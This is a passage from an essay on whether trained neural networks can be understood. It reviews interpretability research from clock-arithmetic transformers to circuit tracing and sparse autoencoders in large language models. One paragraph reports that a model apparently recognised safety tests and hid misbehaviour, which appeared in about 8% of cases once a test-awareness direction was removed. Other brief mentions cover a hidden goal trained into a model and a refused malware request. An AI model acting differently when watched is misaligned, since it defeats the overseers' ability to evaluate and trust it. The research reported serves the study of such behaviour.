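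That is a real but limited success for lesion studies. Hoel complains that neuroscientists struggle to explain anything about the mind without saying where in the brain it happens. Dobs's work goes beyond location, since it suggests that the specialisation arises because a system has to do two tasks well, but it does not explain how the specialised units tell one face from another.

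## Has any trained network been fully explained?

Researchers have gone further than Dobs and explained a few trained networks almost completely, from input to output. These networks are small and perform simple tasks. The best-known one does a kind of clock arithmetic.

### Addition on a clock face

On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 is 3, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to add modulo 113. The network had 512 hidden units and about 227,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised those but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it began to get nearly all of the rest right.

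The trained network turns numbers into angles. On a clock face each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. These add up to 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, which is 3 o'clock.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which give a position on the circle. It then combines two positions using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

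sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 210 and 240 degrees, these come to 0 and 1, the cosine and sine of 90 degrees. Finally, the network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the result, and outputs the answer with the highest score. On the clock face, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998. The network separates them more clearly by using five circles at once. Going up by one moves a number 14 places round the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places round the others. If the five scores count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the next number about −2.

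Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. They found that 433 of the 512 hidden units closely followed a simple formula involving the sines and cosines of a single circle. Replacing those units' activity with the formula's values raised the network's error by only 3% and did not change its accuracy. Removing any one of the five circles from the output made the error much larger. Keeping only the five circles cut the error by 70%, which suggests that what the explanation leaves out was mostly noise.

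The explanation also accounts for the network's sudden improvement during training. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five circles at each stage. The network built up the circles gradually between rounds 1,400 and 9,400, while it still did poorly on new sums. It improved afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

This is full mechanistic understanding. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the approach to networks that learn similar mathematical operations.

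### The same sums, done another way

Similar networks can learn different ways to add. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked with 59 numbers and changed the transformer's attention, which combines information from different positions in the input. In one version, attention always gave equal weight to the two numbers being added. This removed the network's easiest way to multiply, and the trigonometric identities require multiplication.

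This network finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a clock face, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and so do 1 and 2. The midpoint between 7 and 8 lies 225 degrees clockwise from the top, and the midpoint between 1 and 2 lies at 45 degrees, in the opposite direction from the centre. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, and each other sum has its own line. The network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the regions around the lines look like slices. Their name for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found is the Clock.

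Unlike the Clock, the Pizza algorithm can't distinguish between pairs of numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. A network that uses this algorithm should therefore be less confident when its two numbers are nearly opposite, and Zhong and colleagues found this pattern. When they isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network got about a third of the sums right with only that circle but 91% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

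Small changes to a network's width or attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm side by side, and some used more complicated methods. So even when people know exactly what a network has to compute, they can't assume it works like the last one they studied.

It is debatable how different the two algorithms are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as rough versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In both kinds of network, each group of units boosts a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the correct answer is the one that every group boosts. *On the geometry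 and topology of representations* (2025) also re-examines the division between Clocks and Pizzas. The networks can therefore share an algorithm at one level of description and have different algorithms at a more detailed level.

Zhong and colleagues checked what one layer of the Pizza network computes by trying every input, but they didn't explain how the layer computes it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) showed that the layer performs numerical integration. Each hidden unit contributes one thin slice to an estimate of the area under a curve.

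*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network trained to multiply modulo 113 turns multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. Multiplication had seemed much harder to explain than addition because earlier studies found that networks used waves of every frequency for it, instead of a handful. The paper shows that the researchers had been using the wrong kind of wave in their analysis.

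A smaller case, modulo 7, shows how. The powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and then they repeat. Since 2 is the second power and 4 is the fourth, their product is the sixth power, which is 1. Ordinary multiplication agrees, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The network looked opaque until researchers put the numbers from 1 to 112 in the corresponding order for 113. In that order, its activity again consists of a few waves, and its algorithm works like a clock.

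### Where the activity comes to rest

A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so its response depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) developed a general method for explaining such networks. They treat the activity of all the units at one moment as a single point in a space with one dimension for each unit. The point moves as the activity changes. They look for fixed points, which are positions where the point would stay still, and then study how it moves near them.

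A memory that holds one bit shows why this helps. Suppose a single number x changes at the rate x − x³. The rate is zero at three fixed points, −1, 0 and 1. From 0.1, x rises to 1, and from −0.1, it falls to −1. So −1 and 1 are stable and can serve as memories, while 0 is an unstable boundary between them. If an input pushes x from −1 to −0.2, x falls back to −1, but if the input pushes it to 0.2, x continues to 1 and the memory flips. Someone who knows the three fixed points understands the system without following every possible path.

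Nobody can find the fixed points of a large network by solving its equations by hand. Sussillo and Barak's program starts from a state that the network passes through while working and adjusts it to reduce the speed at which the activity changes, until that speed is zero or almost zero. It repeats the search from many starting states. Close to a fixed point, the network behaves almost like a linear system, so researchers can use standard mathematics to work out which directions lead activity back to the point and which lead it away.

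Sussillo and Barak tested the method on a network of 1,000 units that had to remember three bits. Each of its three inputs occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1. Each of its three outputs had to show the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs. The network had one stable fixed point for each of the eight possible combinations of bits, and these points were arranged like the corners of a cube.

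The program found 26 fixed points. Most of the others were saddles, which attract activity from every direction except one. Like the zero in the one-bit memory, they are boundaries between memories. To check this, Sussillo and Barak gave the network weaker pulses than usual. As they increased the strength, the activity passed closer to a saddle and then crossed to the new memory. Two more points, each unstable in four directions, had no obvious use. The explanation covers how 1,000 units together store and switch memories, but it doesn't assign a role to any individual unit.

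The method also works when the activity never settles. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce waves at any of 51 frequencies. For each frequency, they found that the activity looped around a fixed point, and the rate of rotation near that point closely matched the wave's frequency.

### What trained networks have in common

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, including the three-bit memory task. The networks differed in design, size, the rule their units followed and their random starting weights. In the memory task, all the designs converged on much the same arrangement, with stable points for the eight memories and saddles that directed activity between them. *Exploring Flip Flop memories and beyond* (2020)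 found the same cube in networks trained with a different method from Sussillo and Barak's.

The shape of the activity varied much more. By common measures of similarity, an untrained network and a trained one of the same design could be more alike than two trained networks of different designs. Someone who relied on those measures could easily conclude that two networks with the same mechanism worked differently.

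Later studies found more variety in the mechanisms too. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports many solutions to a single task, which fall into a handful of types. Some differences appeared only when researchers tested the networks outside their training conditions. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied thousands of networks and found that ones that performed equally well could work very differently inside. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks learned to switch between rhythms. The units for the slowest rhythm stayed largely separate in every training run, but how the networks switched depended on their starting weights.

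Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, argue that ordinary training favours simple solutions. They trained one network on the three-bit memory task in the usual way, then trained a second with a penalty for activity similar to the first's. The second network learned the task without using stable points, keeping its memories in constantly changing activity. On some tasks, such networks handled difficult new conditions better than ordinary ones.

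Their result suggests that training ordinary networks tends to produce mechanisms that researchers can recognise. It is less helpful for explaining brains. Qian and Pehlevan point out that the activity behind an animal's memory often keeps changing, so the simple solution may not be the one that evolved.

### Transformers with few connections

The networks described so far each do one small job, but a language model does many, and each of its units usually takes part in several. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to train language models whose jobs would be easier to separate. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections.

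They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for each task, a program searched for the smallest set of components that could do the task well with every other component frozen at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

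The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. One unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention component uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal, which determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

A circuit for closing Python lists led to a more impressive test. Each list begins and ends with a square bracket, so a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the code so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other symbol as 0. Among 10 symbols, two opening brackets average 0.2 and one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates the two cases. Among 40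 symbols, two opening brackets average only 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the circuit should wrongly predict a single closing bracket.

Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the complete model made it. Dense models of similar ability made it too, although nobody had traced their circuits. Predicting a failure that nobody had noticed is strong evidence for an explanation.

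A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. With the total number of weights fixed, removing more connections made circuits smaller but made the model worse at predicting code. Larger models improved on both measures, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect that sparse models will probably never match the leading dense ones. They examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still partly spread over several components.

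Sparse models might still help explain dense ones. In an early experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with components that translated its activity into that of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) extracts circuits from existing dense models without training a sparse replacement. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could interpret a much larger share of single weights in sparse models than in dense ones.

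However, a small and readable circuit may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with simple English sentences. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. But the search also found a circuit of about 30 components for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had never learned this task, so the search had in effect built the circuit itself by switching off the right components.

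Another of Drori's tests used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. Every sentence used to find the circuits had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by predicting the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender. The complete model usually got those sentences right.

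Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. He also set the removed components to zero, which gave smaller circuits than freezing the components at their averages but may have made the circuits less faithful. The list circuit is more convincing than these circuits because Gao and colleagues used it to predict mistakes that the complete model makes.

### A network with 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, has a much stricter standard for a full explanation. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. Many of them are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC thinks it has more or less fully understood one with 32 weights, which handles lists of three numbers. Despite substantial effort, it has not fully understood one with 432 weights, which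 handles lists of ten.

ARC wants an explanation to show why a network is as accurate as it is by reasoning from the weights rather than trying examples. It also limits how many facts about the weights the explanation may take as given. Each yes-or-no fact, such as whether a weight is positive, counts as one bit, and the total should not exceed the number of bits of selection that training needed to find the network. For a network with 10 weights, ARC's explanation used about 40 bits, which it judged acceptable. In larger networks, checking every case separately would soon exceed this limit, because the number of cases grows exponentially.

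The researchers did make progress with the 432-weight network. Several of its 16 hidden units track the largest number so far, or the largest number when one particular entry is left out. Tracking the second kind of maximum is enough to solve the task, because leaving out an entry lowers the maximum only if that entry was the largest. The researchers used this idea to design a network by hand, with 22 hidden units, that was right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. But they could not match most of the trained network's units to those in their design.

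With that design, ARC's researchers passed Lillicrap and Kording's test of writing a system without training, but they still couldn't fully explain the trained network. So passing the test may show that someone understands the task, but not that they understand how a particular network does it.

ARC understands a good deal about the network by ordinary standards, and a biologist would be delighted to know as much about a group of 16 neurons. But even this much knowledge can fall short of a full explanation. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August talk, Hilton (2026) still described such networks as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

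### Are simple tasks special?

These cases refute the claim that training always produces unintelligible networks. Nobody assigned roles to the units in the addition network, and its information is spread over hundreds of them, but people can explain how it works. A pessimist therefore has to say which trained networks are opaque and why.

The explained networks were trained on tasks that are easy to describe. A programmer can write addition modulo 113 in one line, and the rule for the three-bit memory takes a sentence. Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compressibility allows for such cases, just as it allows for tic-tac-toe. It implies that networks that have to store many unrelated facts will be hard to explain. If someone shuffled the answers to all 12,769 sums at random, listing them would take about 87,000 bits, and a network could only memorise them, so researchers would find no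 circles in it. None of the explained networks had to store unrelated facts in this way, so explaining them gives little evidence about whether networks that do can be explained.

But the simplicity of a task doesn't fully explain the successes. Finding the second-largest number is simple too, and ARC is still struggling with a network that does it. Multiplication modulo 113 has a one-line rule, but researchers took years to find the right way to analyze the networks that learned it. A network can be hard to explain because it contains many facts or because it does a simple job in an awkward way. Better methods may overcome the second difficulty even if the first remains.

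Knowing the task also helped the researchers. Waves are a natural thing to look for in a network that does clock arithmetic, as are eight stable states in one that stores eight memories. Nobody has a formula for recognising a face or writing a good paragraph, so researchers would have to discover what the network computes as well as how. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models would need automated methods. Gao and colleagues think more capable language models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

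## How much of a large language model can be explained?

Researchers can explain some things a large language model does, such as adding two small numbers, but nobody can yet explain a whole model. Anthropic introduces these models on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, its interpretability research site, by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Doing this well requires many unrelated facts, so language models are a much better test of neural pessimism than networks that only do clock arithmetic.

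### More features than units

One unit in an early image-recognition network became famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models looked even messier. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic rated the units of a small language model in 2023, the median unit scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of units interpretable by its most generous measure.

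The usual explanation is superposition. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept across many units. A feature then corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern of activity over the units, and the directions overlap.

A made-up network with two units and three features shows how this can work. A cat face sets the units to 0.87 and 0.5, a car front sets them to −0.87 and 0.5, and a boat sets them to 0 and −1. To check for a cat face, the next layer multiplies each unit's activity by the value a cat face gives that unit and adds the results. It checks for car fronts and boats the same way.

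| What is in the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat check | Car check | Boat check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car front | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Boat | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat face and car front | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

If the next layer turns negative totals into zero, any feature that appears alone comes through perfectly. Two features that appear together each come through at half strength, so the scheme works well only if features rarely appear together. A recording from unit 2 would show equal responses to cats and cars.

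In a real model with 1,000 units, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.5 here, so the model can represent many more than 1,000 features with little interference.

Robinson's brainstem cells also carried mixtures, but the three-unit example based on them had as many units as commands, so anyone with the formulas could calculate the commands from the units. Algebra alone can't recover three features from two units. To separate the features, we also have to assume that only a few are active at a time.

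### Pulling the features apart

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that uses this assumption. It takes in the activity of a model's units and tries to reproduce it from a much longer list of features, nearly all of them at zero. In its standard form it computes:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the list of activity values at one point in the model, and f is the list of feature strengths. Wₑ and W_d are grids of weights, bₑ and b_d are lists of constants, and ReLU is the rule that turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, with its length fixed at one. The result, x̂, is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise this loss, averaged over a large amount of text:

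L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths of all the features, multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose.

Suppose the input to the two-unit network is a cat, so x is (0.87, 0.5). A cat strength of 1 reproduces this exactly, but so do strengths of 1.5 for cat, 0.5 for car and 0.5 for boat, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the single feature and 0.25 for the mixture, so training favours the single feature. It would settle on a cat strength of 0.95, where the error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.095. The total is then 0.0975, slightly below the 0.1 for a strength of 1. The method therefore allows some error in return for a shorter explanation.

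This loss has no term for meaning, so researchers look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and try to name what they have in common. Many features match recognisable concepts, but often at an awkward level of detail. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that a model completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because each feature was active in only some of the contexts in which the model uses the word.

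The errors also matter more than they might seem to. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the activity at one layer of a language model with a leading sparse autoencoder's reconstruction usually leaves the model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Studying a whole circuit would mean making this replacement at many layers at once.

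### Tracing a computation

To explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers need to know how its features affect one another, not just which ones are active. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for finding this out, called circuit tracing. Researchers split the model's activity into parts, describe the parts, work out how they interact and test the result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out this approach in detail.

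Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. While an autoencoder reproduces the activity it receives, a transcoder predicts the output of a layer of hidden units from the layer's input, so the transcoder's features can stand in for the units. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones, which shortens the chains of features that people have to follow. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, had 30 million features.

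Replacing the model's hidden units with the transcoder's features produces the replacement model. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in half of test cases. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence.

A replacement model that is wrong half the time can't explain much, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add back whatever the features failed to reconstruct and fix attention at the values it had in the original model. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is no evidence that the two models work the same way.

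The researchers then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible outputs. The strength of each arrow is the first node's activity times the weight between the two nodes. If a feature with an activity of 2 connects to another with a weight of 0.3, it contributes 0.6, and the contributions arriving at a feature add up to its activity once they pass its threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the less important nodes, typically nine out of ten, which loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. People then group the remaining features that have similar roles.

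The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers test it on that model. They usually reverse the activity of a group of features and check whether the features downstream change as the graph implies. For example, when the 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two main paths to "basketball". One leads from the words "plays" and "sport" to features for naming sports in general, and the other leads from Michael Jordan to features related to basketball. Suppressing either starting point made "basketball" much less likely but had a smaller effect on the other starting point, as expected of parallel paths.

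### How 36 + 59 becomes 95

In the clearest example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=", and one path in the graph estimates the size of the answer while another finds its last digit.

The size path starts from features for numbers near 30 and near 59 and leads to a feature for sums of roughly 92. The digit path starts from features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9. These activate a feature for that pair of endings, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table and leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Only one number within five of 92 ends in 5, so the two paths together give 95.

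Features of this kind can't go straight from the two numbers to "the sum ends in 5". Each one adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second, and becomes active if the total is above zero. Suppose a feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions in different pairs, so together they add up to the same positive amount, and at least one of them must be above zero. A feature meant to detect sums of 5 would therefore also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model needs an extra step, which the table entries provide.

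Ameisen and colleagues tested this account by suppressing features in the model. When they suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 6, the digit path collapsed but the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. This is the expected answer if the model added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept the size estimate. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. So the account correctly predicts which part of the answer will go wrong but does not reliably predict what that part will change to.

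The researchers went beyond one sum to look at all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that most connections between the features involved made sense across the whole set. This also exposed mistakes they had made by relying on examples of ordinary text. For example, they had taken the feature for a 6 and a 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 usually came next. They expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer concepts, where nobody can list every case.

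There is more than one good description of the same arithmetic. In concurrent work, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found patterns in language models that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, much like the circles in the networks that do clock arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of that method, although a few, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit the wave description.

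### What the graphs leave out

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Even those accounts are partial, because the researchers leave out many of a graph's features when they summarise it.

The largest transcoder for Haiku left about 22% of the activity it was meant to reproduce unexplained, and the one for the 18-layer model left about 12%. The gaps are much more serious for some prompts than others. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malicious software in garbled spelling, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, which have no incoming arrows, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

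The replacement model can also match the original's activity while working differently. Across many pairs of features, the influence that a graph assigned to one feature over another correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When the researchers made the same changes in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew over the following layers until the graphs were poor guides to the size of an effect.

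Holding the attention fixed leaves even more unexplained. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, but not that the model attended to the earlier one because it followed "Aunt". Researchers had already worked this out in much smaller models with older methods. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War shows the model copying the letter next to the right answer, but not how it picked out 1945.

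Anthropic dealt with part of this problem a few months later. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains where a model's attention goes in terms of interactions between features, and adds that information to the graphs. Anthropic also released tools that let other researchers try the method on open models. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps a model took.

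### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then gave them lower priority. It explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activity with a given number of features. These scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful.

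Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data than one trained directly on a model's activity. This prediction was mostly wrong. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model.

Google DeepMind describes a case in which Anthropic succeeded with a much simpler tool. Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour found none in Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers compared the model's activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. With the direction removed, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would provide cleaner directions, but they did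 no better than this simpler method.

The team still considers them powerful for finding things nobody was looking for. They helped researchers discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place, and uncover a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model.

These results count against one tool, but it is less clear that they count against explaining the models at all. A classifier can work well without anyone understanding it, and a correct explanation may not make it work better. Still, practical tests guard against attractive but shallow results like those Jonas and Kording got from their microprocessor.

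### From brains to machines

Hoel reasons from networks to brains, but Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reason in the other direction in their 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that complex systems, including brains, are hard to explain from the parts up, and that we should expect the same of large AI models. They would prefer researchers to work from the top down, starting with patterns across a whole network.

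If the main reason to think that brains are opaque is that networks are, then brains add nothing to the case that networks are opaque. The same holds in reverse, so each claim needs its own evidence. Slow progress in explaining language models is better evidence of real opacity than slow progress in explaining brains, because the latter may be largely due to poor access to the brain.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's stronger point is that a full account of a language model in terms of millions of features might be as unhelpful as a list of the molecules in a glass of water. Ameisen and colleagues partly agree. They had to group features by hand before their graphs made sense, and they think future methods will need features at several levels of abstraction. The disagreement is about where to start. A good top-down account of how a model's large-scale patterns interact would also be a mechanistic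 explanation. Like Robinson's retreat to higher levels, it would be compatible with the weak form of neural pessimism but not with the stronger ones.

### Turning activity into sentences

Anthropic's researchers have since tried describing a model's activity in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. One copy receives the activity from a single point in the original model and writes a few paragraphs about it. The other tries to reconstruct the activity from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions.

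The researchers score each reconstruction on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activity and 1 is perfect. Their pairs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on summaries of the text that the model had read. Further training raised their scores to 0.6 to 0.8.

One test used a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the end of that line, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activity already included "rabbit", the word the model later used for its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, changed related words to match, and turned both versions back into activity. They added the difference between the two to the model's activity. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead.

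The descriptions have also helped researchers find the causes of faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to training examples that paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers.

These descriptions are much easier to read than a graph, but they can be wrong. If a text mentions a dynasty, the description may include a king the text doesn't mention. The researchers therefore trust general themes and repeated claims more than details. The descriptions also cover what the activity represents at one point, not the steps that produced it. Because another language model writes them, the explanation itself depends on an opaque system.

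But they do bear on Lillicrap and Kording's argument. A few paragraphs preserve most of the variation in a list of thousands of numbers, so a model's state at one moment can be described fairly briefly in words. That doesn't make the model itself compressible, because turning the words back into numbers takes a large network with a vast store of knowledge.

Another recent tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. If the model were asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a researcher might hope to find "Texas". The lens relies on averages of how much a small change in the activity at one layer would affect later activity, and some positions in a text make these averages noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version called the J++ lens that groups similar activity and mostly discards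 the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it found intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

### Are single units readable after all?

Cammarata, who is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field was wrong to give up on single units. He helped find the early evidence for superposition and now believes that he and his colleagues misread it. In one of their example circuits, a car feature seemed to spread into units for dogs, apparently to be stored there for later use. But he has found that nothing later in the network reads that combination.

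He also retrained the image network in which almost no units in the last layer had made sense. He kept the size and training data the same but used modern improvements to the architecture, and people could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the units in that layer. Across versions that varied in size by a factor of 300, he found that units in smaller networks covered broader categories, such as all cars rather than one kind of car. Superposition implies that a smaller network should instead pack more unrelated things into each unit.

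Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to the way units grow during training. One unit in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters in a row. The finished unit's responses would seem arbitrary to someone who didn't know this history. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of units have one main job (counting strong positive and strong negative activity separately), about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain mysterious. He warns that these figures depend on what counts as a single job and how much weak activity is included.

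*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested the idea in another model from the same family. The researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of unit activity each time the model ran, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on units and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also guess the unit's activity on each token. When the researchers silenced a unit, substituting these guesses for its strong activity undid 73% of the repairable damage.

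Random text is an easy comparison, because a description such as "Colorado" would separate passages about Colorado from almost anything else, even if the unit also responded to Utah. The substitution test is more convincing because it affects what the model does. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in these results, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with the company.

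If Cammarata is right, even the weak form of neural pessimism is too strong for large language models, because most single units have describable roles. But a large model has more than a million hidden units, and a short description of each would not explain the model. Researchers would still have to work out how the units combine, as they do with features. They would, however, be studying the model's own parts, so they would no longer have to worry that a replacement works differently from the original.

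### Aiming for partial explanations

Neel Nanda, who led the study of clock arithmetic, now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that the most ambitious kind of interpretability he had once hoped for was probably dead. He saw no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking before competition pushes companies to deploy very powerful ones.

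His team's reasons are partly technical. Features overlap across layers as well as within them. Models often compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes these experiments hard to interpret. The reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders show no sign of disappearing. Models now also reason in long chains, use other software and respond to what happens, so an explanation of one token covers a tiny part of what they do. Google DeepMind does not rule out complete reverse engineering with more time and investment. It recommends that most researchers choose a practical problem, try the simplest methods first and judge explanations by whether they lead to correct predictions.

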